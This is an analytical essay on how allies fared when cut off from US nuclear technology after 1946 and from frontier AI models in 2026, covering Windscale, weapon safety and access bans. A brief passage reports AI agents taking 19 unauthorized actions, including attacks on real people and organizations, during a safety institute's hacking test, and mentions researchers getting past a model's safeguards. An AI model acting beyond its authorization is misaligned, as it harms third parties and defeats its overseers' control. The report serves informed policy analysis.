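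The fuel had probably been burning for two days before anyone noticed. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) describes how the operators turned up the fans on 10 October to cool the pile, which fed the fire. Detectors in the chimney then picked up radioactivity, and the operators looked into a channel and saw flames.

About 120 channels were soon on fire. Workers tried to push the burning cartridges out with steel rods, but the heat had bent many of them. Carbon dioxide had little effect. The remaining option was water, which could react with the hot metal to produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, decided to use it despite the risk on the morning of 11 October. The water seemed to do nothing at first, but the fire died down when he also switched off the fans. The fire had burned uranium and the aluminium alloy around it, and Hampshire estimates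 that roughly 11 tons of uranium were involved.

### The harm, and the report Macmillan withheld

The fire killed nobody at the time. The main danger to the public was radioactive iodine, which settles on grass, gets into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. The authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

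Estimates based on the amount of radioactive material released suggest the fire caused about 190 cancers over the following decades, roughly 100 of them fatal. Studies of patients have not found them. *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers* (2010) followed the workers involved in the fire for 50 years and found no measurable effect on their health, though the group was too small to reveal a minor one. Devanney reports that McNally and colleagues found slightly more thyroid cancer among people who were under 20 and living in Cumbria in 1957 than in the rest of England, but about the same excess among Cumbrians born after the fire. These findings don't contradict the estimate, because a hundred deaths spread over decades and millions of people would be very hard to detect.

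Penney took ten days to interview 37 people and reported on 26 October. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted to publish his report in full. Macmillan thought it had "been prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and kept it secret because he feared that such candour would shake public confidence in the nuclear programme. According to Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that later printed the report, Macmillan also thought its account of British failings could jeopardize cooperation with the Americans. The public got a shorter white paper that put some of the blame on the operators' judgement, which Arnold considered unfair. Even Hinton, by then head of the electricity industry, could not see the full report. It remained classified until 1988.

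Macmillan had a reason to hide what had gone wrong in the fire, because he was close to regaining access to American technology. This is probably the clearest link between the American cut-off and British safety. Any ally that must look careful to get technology may be tempted to conceal its accidents. In this case the damage to safety was limited, because Britain closed both piles and the fire led it to create an independent nuclear inspectorate.

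### How far isolation was to blame

The usual argument is that Britain lacked American experience with graphite and hurried because it had to do everything alone. La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident* makes both points, which are easier to judge separately.

| Cause | Would American help have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of stored energy | Quite possibly |
| Cooling with air | Perhaps, but Britain had its own reasons |
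| Tritium production in an unsuitable reactor | Only if Britain had then not wanted its own hydrogen bomb |
| Too few thermometers, in the wrong places | Perhaps |
| Brief instructions and unclear responsibility for safety | Probably not |

The strongest case for blaming isolation concerns the energy stored in the graphite. Nuclear Engineering International says the pile was built before anyone knew it would need Wigner releases. Singmaster writes in *Windscale, Cumbria* that Britain had been told of the Wigner effect and failed to take account of it. His only evidence is an obituary of Wigner, but the two accounts are compatible. Someone can know that graphite stores energy without knowing how much a particular reactor holds, or what the readings look like when a release is going wrong. British operators could have picked up some of this tacit knowledge from Americans, who ran air-cooled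 graphite reactors at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven.

The history of the chimney filters also suggests that more contact would have helped. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit to Harwell, the British atomic research centre, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire. The chairman of the design committee, Leonard Owen, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, then visited the United States and, even with the McMahon Act in force, came back convinced that the piles needed filters. The chimneys were already going up, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, and the engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". Radioactive material still escaped during the fire, but the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty two years on* credits the filters with preventing a catastrophe.

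Britain's choice of air cooling is harder to blame on isolation. The British knew that the American plutonium reactors at Hanford used water. They rejected water cooling because a water-cooled reactor could run out of control if the supply failed, and Britain had little empty land to put around one. The one suitable remote site would have needed a large water purification plant and might have delayed the project by two years. Safety was therefore one reason for choosing air, although hot uranium could burn in it.

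British managers have even less excuse for how they ran the pile, because they didn't need American secrets to write proper instructions or assign duties clearly. By October 1957 they had carried out seven Wigner releases and knew the procedure was unreliable. Yet the only written guidance for the man in charge was a memo of less than a hundred words, according to David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. Mosey also found that nobody had clearly defined the duties of the site's safety, medical and radiation officers.

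Haste probably mattered more at Windscale than missing knowledge, and isolation explains only part of the haste. Britain already wanted its own bomb when Congress passed the 1946 Act, and in 1957 it was hurrying to beat a test ban. But it wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to win back American help, so the cut-off was still adding to the strain on Windscale eleven years later. If Congress had left the exchange open, Britain would probably have built plutonium reactors anyway, but the reactors would probably have had better instruments, and their operators could have asked the Americans for advice.

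### France, and the allies that held back

France had even less help than Britain. The United States had never admitted it to the wartime partnership, though a few French scientists worked on the project in Canada. France tested a bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, long before the United States began to help its weapons programme. Its first plutonium reactor, at Marcoule, also used graphite and air, but France had no accident on the scale of Windscale, so isolation doesn't make such an accident inevitable. The comparison slightly favours France, because the Marcoule reactor started up in 1956, six years after the first Windscale pile, and by then governments had released a great deal of reactor research at a UN conference in Geneva.

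Britain and France built their own bombs, but most American allies have not. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea. They found that a promise of protection significantly reduces an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, similarly conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without "ironclad" guarantees acquire nuclear weapons.

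Britain fits this pattern fairly well, since it decided to build a bomb two years before NATO existed. France fits less well because it was a founding member of NATO. Monteiro and Debs could reply that French leaders did not consider the American promise ironclad, but it is hard to say in advance which promises are. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the statistics, because Washington may prefer to protect countries it doesn't expect to build a bomb.

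A country can also restrain an ally by threatening to withdraw its protection. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons partly by threatening to abandon it. The threat worked because West Germany relied on American troops and had no other protector. American pressure also led South Korea to drop the weapons programme it had started in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its soldiers.

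These studies are about military protection, whereas the McMahon Act took away technology, and did so unconditionally. West Germany could keep its American troops by giving up the bomb, but Britain could not have regained American reactor data by cancelling its own programme or running Windscale more carefully. The Act therefore gave Washington very little influence over what Britain built or how safely.

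## What happened when allies lost access to American AI models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners, including its allies, from using two American AI models. It lifted the ban 18 days later. In September it asked American companies to keep new models from British safety testers until its own testers had finished, and it reportedly dropped that request in October. Both episodes were much shorter than the twelve years that followed the McMahon Act, but they are the best evidence so far of what allies do when they lose access to frontier AI.

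### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable was on general sale and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Before the ban, the programme had given healthcare, power and water organizations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

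Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on Friday 12 June, PBS reported. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone, apparently except the US government. Officials and executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

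The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any foreign person's access. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. No one had applied that rule worldwide before. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Legion, a legal-technology start-up with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

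The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. White House adviser David Sacks replied that the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

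Allied governments could do nothing to settle the dispute, whoever was right. The requirements applied to Anthropic, so Britain and Japan could not have regained access by adopting safety rules of their own, and this was therefore not a case of conditional access.

### Who got access back

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the ban. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the *New York Post* that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" (Wakerell-Cruz, 2026, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*). But this was one anonymous official's account, and the talks had not ended. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders had talked to Lutnick about a way to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

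The first exemptions went to American organizations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, a number reported by Fortune (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too, so a British engineer at an approved American company had access that British companies lacked. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch.

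Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

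Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on what the company promised:

- earlier access for US government testers, both to important new models and to their safeguards
- quick warning of serious ways around those safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research with the government
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. The ban therefore produced some safety work, but the promises of access and warnings were made to Washington and did nothing to protect allies from another sudden cut-off.

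Some allied organizations went without Mythos, the stronger model, for well beyond the 18 days of the formal ban. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos came back to American organizations first, while Anthropic and the government discussed when foreign partners could have it. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government was also approving the companies' lists of partners by mid-July, though the White House called the process voluntary. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

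### The request to keep models from British testers

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The leading companies have let it test models before release, but they do so voluntarily and can stop.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK's AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organizations did get it, and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

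On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The American explanation, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

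This reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Whoever has it first can repair their own systems before anyone else can use it to attack them. It is less clear that giving British government testers access for a few weeks would have put those systems at risk. The main danger would be theft, which becomes more likely with every extra holder of a model. But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AISI, said in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping models from the AISI did not fix the larger weakness, which was the companies' own security.

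The claim about every new model is also hard to check. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That fits the policy only if American testers had finished with Astra first. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not compare the request with the written rules.

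The request may not explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. *Politico* reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying, but the company had released the model more than three weeks before the request became public and has not given a reason. Its announcement said only that it was coordinating with the government to bring in more domestic and international partners.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says this followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, had no immediate confirmation from the White House or the companies. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the AISI published in December, supports the report. It describes a test of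 a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

### What the AISI missed

The June ban came too late to stop the AISI's pre-release testing of Fable 5. The institute, American officials and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The ban would have interrupted any work the British testers wanted to do after the launch.

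| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

It is unclear whether the three models released on 22 September were withheld from the AISI before launch, because *Politico*'s report appeared two days after they came out. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats them as the ones the White House had in mind, but neither company confirmed whether the AISI had already seen them. Once they were on sale, the institute could at least test the public versions like any other customer.

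The AISI's tests of earlier models show that a model's abilities can change a good deal between versions. In April the AISI reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Results for Mythos 5 are therefore a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1.

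The institute's most worrying result came in August, when it recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a test of hacking ability, including attacks on real people and organizations. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute knew of no harm. The AISI also cautioned that its test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Still, Mythos 5.1 came out the following month, and the institute did not get to check it before release.

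The harm to safety depends on whether the AISI would have found something the American testers didn't. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. But American testers did examine Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic at first limited it to a set of American organizations. There is no public sign that the missed test led to an accident. A longer exclusion would probably do more harm, because testers who don't see new models gradually lose their skill.

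The AISI's dependence on goodwill may also affect what it is willing to publish. The institute embarrassed two American companies in August and lost access to a new model from one of them in September. Nothing suggests that the embarrassment led to the loss of access, and Washington gave a different reason for its request. However, a tester that relies on a company for access to each new model has some reason to go easy on that company. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

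### How the allies responded

The ban gave allied politicians a strong argument for building their own AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. Losing access overnight probably also made allied governments less eager to buy American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the ban undermined the American programme to promote AI exports (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

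Yet most of the allies' large programmes for independent AI predate the June 2026 ban, so they can't count as responses to it. Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI in November 2024, and Canada announced a strategy worth up to C$2 billion for domestic computing power the next month. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Britain followed later that year with up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. These governments already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers before the ban.

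A week after the ban, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. Intelligence agencies rarely choose a supplier in a week, so this work had probably started before the ban.

The most plausible effect of the ban is the growth of the EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for them. By 13 November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was describing seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion, and said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The ban may have contributed to this growth, but AI also became much more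 capable over those 21 months, which would have raised European ambitions anyway.

In the short term, allied leaders mostly tried to regain access. Von der Leyen said at the G7 that Europe and the United States needed to be strong partners on AI, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). At a lunch with the leaders on 17 June, five days into the ban, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada, one of the excluded allies, supported the idea, although the meeting produced nothing binding.

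Britain lobbied for access and tried to protect itself from the technology. In October the government planned to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches and to use frontier AI to defend its own departments. Earlier in the year its National Cyber Security Centre had launched Cyber Shield, which uses frontier AI in national defence, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. If these defences run on American models, Britain will be more exposed to the next cut-off. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards.

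By early December, none of this amounted to the hurried rival programme that supporters of sharing warn about. However, less than six months had passed, and a large data centre takes longer than that to build.

### A warning that reached Britain quickly

Washington was much more willing to share a discovery about encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The United States also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British officials confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms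 in current use, and posed no immediate threat.

It isn't public when the Americans briefed Britain or how much they told it, so "quickly" means only that the British knew no later than a few days after the public announcement. Even so, this contrasts with September, when Washington wanted British testers to wait their turn.

Part of the explanation may be that Britain needed only a warning, since it could start moving to safer encryption without the AI model that found the weakness. The United States also had a direct interest in warning Britain, because the two governments constantly exchange secrets and an attacker could read American ones on a badly protected British network. The two countries have also shared codebreaking methods under the signals-intelligence pact since 1946, so officials on both sides had long practice in handling this kind of news, whereas the AISI has no comparable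 history.

### How 2026 compares with 1946

| | From 1946 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Twelve years, with some exchange from 1948 | 18 days for the ban; about six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal |
| Legal form | An Act of Congress with criminal penalties | A letter to one company, then an informal request |
| What the United States withheld | Knowledge of how to make bombs and reactors | The use of two finished models, then early access for testing |
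| The ally's alternatives | Build its own, using scientists from the joint project | Use other models, wait, or start a long and costly programme |

Much of the difference in duration comes from how each restriction was imposed. Britain needed Congress to change the law before full cooperation could resume, whereas Lutnick could end the June ban with another letter. A mistaken ban is easier to correct when it is made by letter, but access is also less dependable, since an official can impose a new ban in an afternoon. The companies also wanted to sell to foreigners, so allies had a powerful lobby in Washington, which Britain lacked in 1946.

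An ally's ability to respond depends on what the United States withheld. British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about the bomb, and Congress could not take that knowledge back. By contrast, a company that has used Fable over the internet has learned very little about how to build it. Allied countries have skilled AI researchers, but using a finished model does not give them the computing power or the experience to train one at that scale.

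The allies also had less reason to hurry than Britain did in 1946. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June ban, so most foreign customers could switch to a slightly worse model the same day. Britain had no substitute for an atomic bomb of its own, yet it still took about five months after the McMahon Act to formally decide to build one.

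## Did nuclear safety practice pass to allies?

After 1958, the United States gave British weapon designers a complete warhead design and the use of an American test site, far more than an ally gets from using an American AI model over the internet. If safety practice ever passes to allies along with a dangerous technology, it should have done so here, and much of it did. But Britain never put coded locks, or PALs, on its own bombs, while France, which had much less American help, uses codes.

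### What Britain had to do to qualify

In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally again. The ally had to have already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. The president also had to find that the ally could keep the information secure and that sharing it served the alliance, as Representative Chet Holifield recalled at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear matters. These conditions covered capability and security but not weapon safety, so a country whose bombs might go off in a hangar fire could meet them, as Britain more or less did.

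The Mutual Defence Agreement followed in July 1958. It let the US and UK exchange information indefinitely, but a provision added in 1959 for transferring nuclear material and equipment had an end date, so they had to keep renewing it. The latest amendment removed that date, which was December 2024 according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact* (2024).

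An indefinite agreement makes American supply more dependable, which gives Britain less reason to keep a costly fallback. The disadvantage is that the two governments no longer have to defend the agreement to Parliament and Congress every ten years or so. These renewals were among the few regular chances for outsiders to ask how the arrangement was working.

### From steel balls to one-point safety

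Violet Club, which the Royal Air Force received in 1958, shows what British weapons were like just before the Americans began to help. It was an implosion bomb, and its explosive was designed to fire at 72 points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point and squeeze the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if this produces no significant nuclear yield. Under the American standard, a formal design requirement since 1968, detonation at any one point must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

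Violet Club held more than a critical mass of highly enriched uranium, enough to sustain a chain reaction if packed together. The designers spread it into a thin hollow sphere to prevent this, but a fire in the bomb store or a collision on the airfield could have crushed the sphere and started the reaction. So they put a rubber bag inside the sphere and filled it with steel balls, eventually 133,000 of them, held in by a plastic bung.

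Ground crew had to drain the balls once the bomb was in the aircraft, so it was live before take-off and the RAF couldn't fly it on exercises or keep it in the air on alert. In cold weather the balls could freeze together, so the designers supplied an electric blanket. In 1960 a bung came out and the balls spilled across a hangar floor, leaving the bomb without its protection. One of the designers had told the Air Staff that his laboratory was almost completely sure the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion, but could not guarantee it without a test.

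British designers weren't uniquely careless. In 1952 the Americans had tested a large uranium bomb with a similar arrangement, a removable chain of aluminium and boron in the hollow core. But the United States was able to run safety trials, while Britain was hurrying to get a very powerful bomb into service before its hydrogen bomb was ready.

By 1963 the RAF had replaced this warhead with Red Snow, which British engineers based on an American design, the Mark 28. Two accidents later tested the safety of the Mark 28. In January 1966 a US bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and dropped four Mark 28 bombs. The conventional explosive in two of them went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the surrounding fields, but there was no nuclear explosion. A crash near Thule in Greenland in 1968 also scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

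Red Snow was not an exact copy of the American warhead, though. Arms Control Wonk's *Britain's Independent Deterrent* (2008) quotes an explanation from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds British warheads, that parts of the American design did not meet the requirements of the Ordnance Board, the body that assessed British weapons for service. Engineers modified the warhead and ran trials in Australia, after which it no longer fitted the American casing. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the article, heard a less flattering explanation on a visit to the establishment, that British factories couldn't make the warhead to the American specification. The two explanations may both be true. The original's test record did not fully apply to the modified warhead, and Britain couldn't run a nuclear test of its own version before 1961 because the nuclear powers had agreed to pause testing.

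The United States helped Britain achieve one-point safety more by letting it test warheads than by supplying a design. *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019) uses British archives to trace the bomb that the RAF and Royal Navy relied on from the 1960s. In March 1962, under the 1958 agreement, British scientists tested a new warhead called Cleo at the Nevada Test Site. It was one-point safe by design and produced the expected yield of about ten kilotons. A second Nevada test that December confirmed a version with a smaller core, which needed no mechanical device to keep it safe. These designs became the basis for most British nuclear weapons after 1965. Lewis lists the WE 177 as a British version of an American bomb, though he warns that his list may be wrong. Walker's account is more convincing because it is based on documents.

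The change in organization was probably just as important. Walker found that Air Staff officials involved the Ordnance Board while the WE 177 was still being designed, whereas they had asked it to approve earlier bombs only after they were finished. The development programme included about 400 trials. Nothing in his account suggests that the Americans asked for this. Britain had learned from its own bad experience, and the agreement gave its engineers somewhere to check the results. Britain might have reached one-point safety alone, but it had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1958 and would have struggled to find another place to test a new design.

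### Two reviews, 1990 and 1992

Allies were still sharing safety lessons across the Atlantic thirty years later. In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report, describes fears that an accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The government had already taken short-range attack missiles off its alert bombers, and new computer simulations had suggested that some American warheads were not one-point safe after all.

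The British government responded by asking Ronald Oxburgh, the Defence Ministry's chief scientific adviser, to review its own weapons "in the light of any relevant aspects" of the American report, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. He reported in 1992, about a year and a half after Drell. The government accepted all 20 of his published recommendations, including a formal review of each weapon's design every seven years and a "champion" to audit the ministry's safety work (Hansard, 1992). By July 1996 it had carried out 18 of them (Hansard, 1996).

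Advice went the other way too. Britain already had a permanent, independent committee on nuclear weapon safety, and the defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, told Parliament that Drell had recommended that the United States create a similar one. A junior partner can apparently have better institutions, in some respects, than the ally that supplies most of its technology.

The Oxburgh review's effect on the safety of British weapons is harder to judge. Oxburgh found that no weapon needed significant redesign, and the ministry presented his report as confirmation that its standards were high. Hansard (1992) records a minister's assurance that each design in the active stockpile had been declared one-point safe before it entered service. The ministry was judging its own work, so this assurance warrants some caution. Drell's panel had also worried about the American Trident II missile, because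 its warheads sit around a rocket motor and contain explosive that a fire or impact can set off fairly easily. Britain was about to deploy the same missile, with the same layout. Oxburgh thought Trident would be at least as safe as the Polaris missile it replaced and saw no reason to reject it if the full safety case was completed.

Accidents involving British nuclear weapons are too rare to show whether American help reduced their number. Nukewatch's *UK Nuclear Weapon Safety*, which reproduces a government list, reports seven between 1966 and 2001, none of which released radioactive material.

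### Token custody in Europe

In NATO Europe, sharing nuclear weapons at first reduced their safety and only later improved it. During the late 1950s, the United States placed many of its nuclear weapons with allied forces. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until war broke out, but an allied aircraft that had to take off within minutes needed its bomb already on board. In practice, a few American guards watched over weapons that allied crews were ready to use.

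Holifield and other members of the Joint Committee went to see this for themselves in November and December 1960. They visited 15 sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to a State Department summary in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had earlier objected when the State Department tried to send its own representative. The committee concluded that American custody was "fictional". Holifield later told the Joint Chiefs' chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, that the Americans had had "very little real custody". At one base, officers relied on ordinary local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

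The committee worried most about a coup or sabotage in an unstable country, and thought Jupiter missile sites in Italy and Turkey were especially vulnerable. It also expected more accidents. Its proposals included at least two American guards for each weapon in transit, more Americans trained to deal with nuclear accidents, and training manuals in the languages allied soldiers spoke.

Harold Agnew, who later carried China's request for coded locks to Washington, was on the trip as a consultant. He suggested an electronic lock with its master control in American hands, so that a rebellious colonel who seized a weapon couldn't use it. Weapons laboratories started work on the lock soon afterwards. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy read the committee's report in 1961 and then stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

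In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks. They could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law on American control, prevent American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available equipment would help greatly against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized firing. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because thieves with enough time might get around the lock. Full protection would require a self-destruct mechanism.

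He also gave Kennedy five options, which the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records. Each row includes the weapons in the rows above it.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied aircraft at quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All other weapons for allied forces, except British forces based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
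| 3 | Weapons for British forces based in Britain | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | Weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Weapons for American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option, which also covered American forces, although including them more than doubled the cost. Equal treatment may have made the locks easier for allies to accept, because locks fitted only to their weapons would have been a fairly plain sign of distrust.

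This went further than Congress had intended. Holifield told Lemnitzer that his committee did not see the need for locks on weapons aboard American ships and wholly in American hands. Lemnitzer feared that if a nuclear strike destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, American troops would be left holding weapons they couldn't arm. "We can be disarmed in effect," he warned. Wiesner answered that commanders could give the code to any level they liked, including the American guard beside the weapon. That would keep the weapon as ready to use as before but give up much of the extra protection.

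The lock would probably have come later without the allies. American officers might eventually have worried enough about their own troops, but Holifield's committee went to Europe because foreign soldiers had American bombs. Sharing the bombs created the hazard that prompted the lock, and within months American officials were explaining the device to Moscow.

### Why British bombs had no codes

Britain knew about permissive action links (PALs) from the start, because Kennedy's order covered American weapons assigned to British forces, but it didn't put them on its own weapons. Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, relays a BBC report that until 1998 an officer could arm a British bomb by turning a key like the one for a bicycle lock, with no code and no second person turning another key.

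British bombs were harder to set off than this suggests. According to Walker, the WE 177 needed at least five inputs before it would explode, along with the right power supply and release conditions from the aircraft. In 1964 the committee in charge of it also decided to add a lock over its setting switches. A thief with the key couldn't simply set the bomb off on the ground, but these measures did much less to stop a crew that had an aircraft and had decided to use the bomb.

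According to Smith's summary of the BBC's findings, the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary in 1966 that ministers needed "ironclad" control over the weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its senior officers might defy clear orders. This argument is weak, because a lock is meant to protect against the rare officer who can't be trusted, and nobody can identify him in advance.

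A better argument for doing without codes was that Britain is small and was within easy reach of Soviet missiles, so a surprise attack could have killed the prime minister and everyone else who knew the codes. A submarine at sea would then have been unable to fire, and an enemy that expected this might have been more tempted to attack. To deal with this problem, each prime minister writes a letter of instructions that stays locked in a safe on every missile submarine. The system works only if the crew can fire without hearing from London, so it depends on the crew's obedience, with several people needed to launch a missile.

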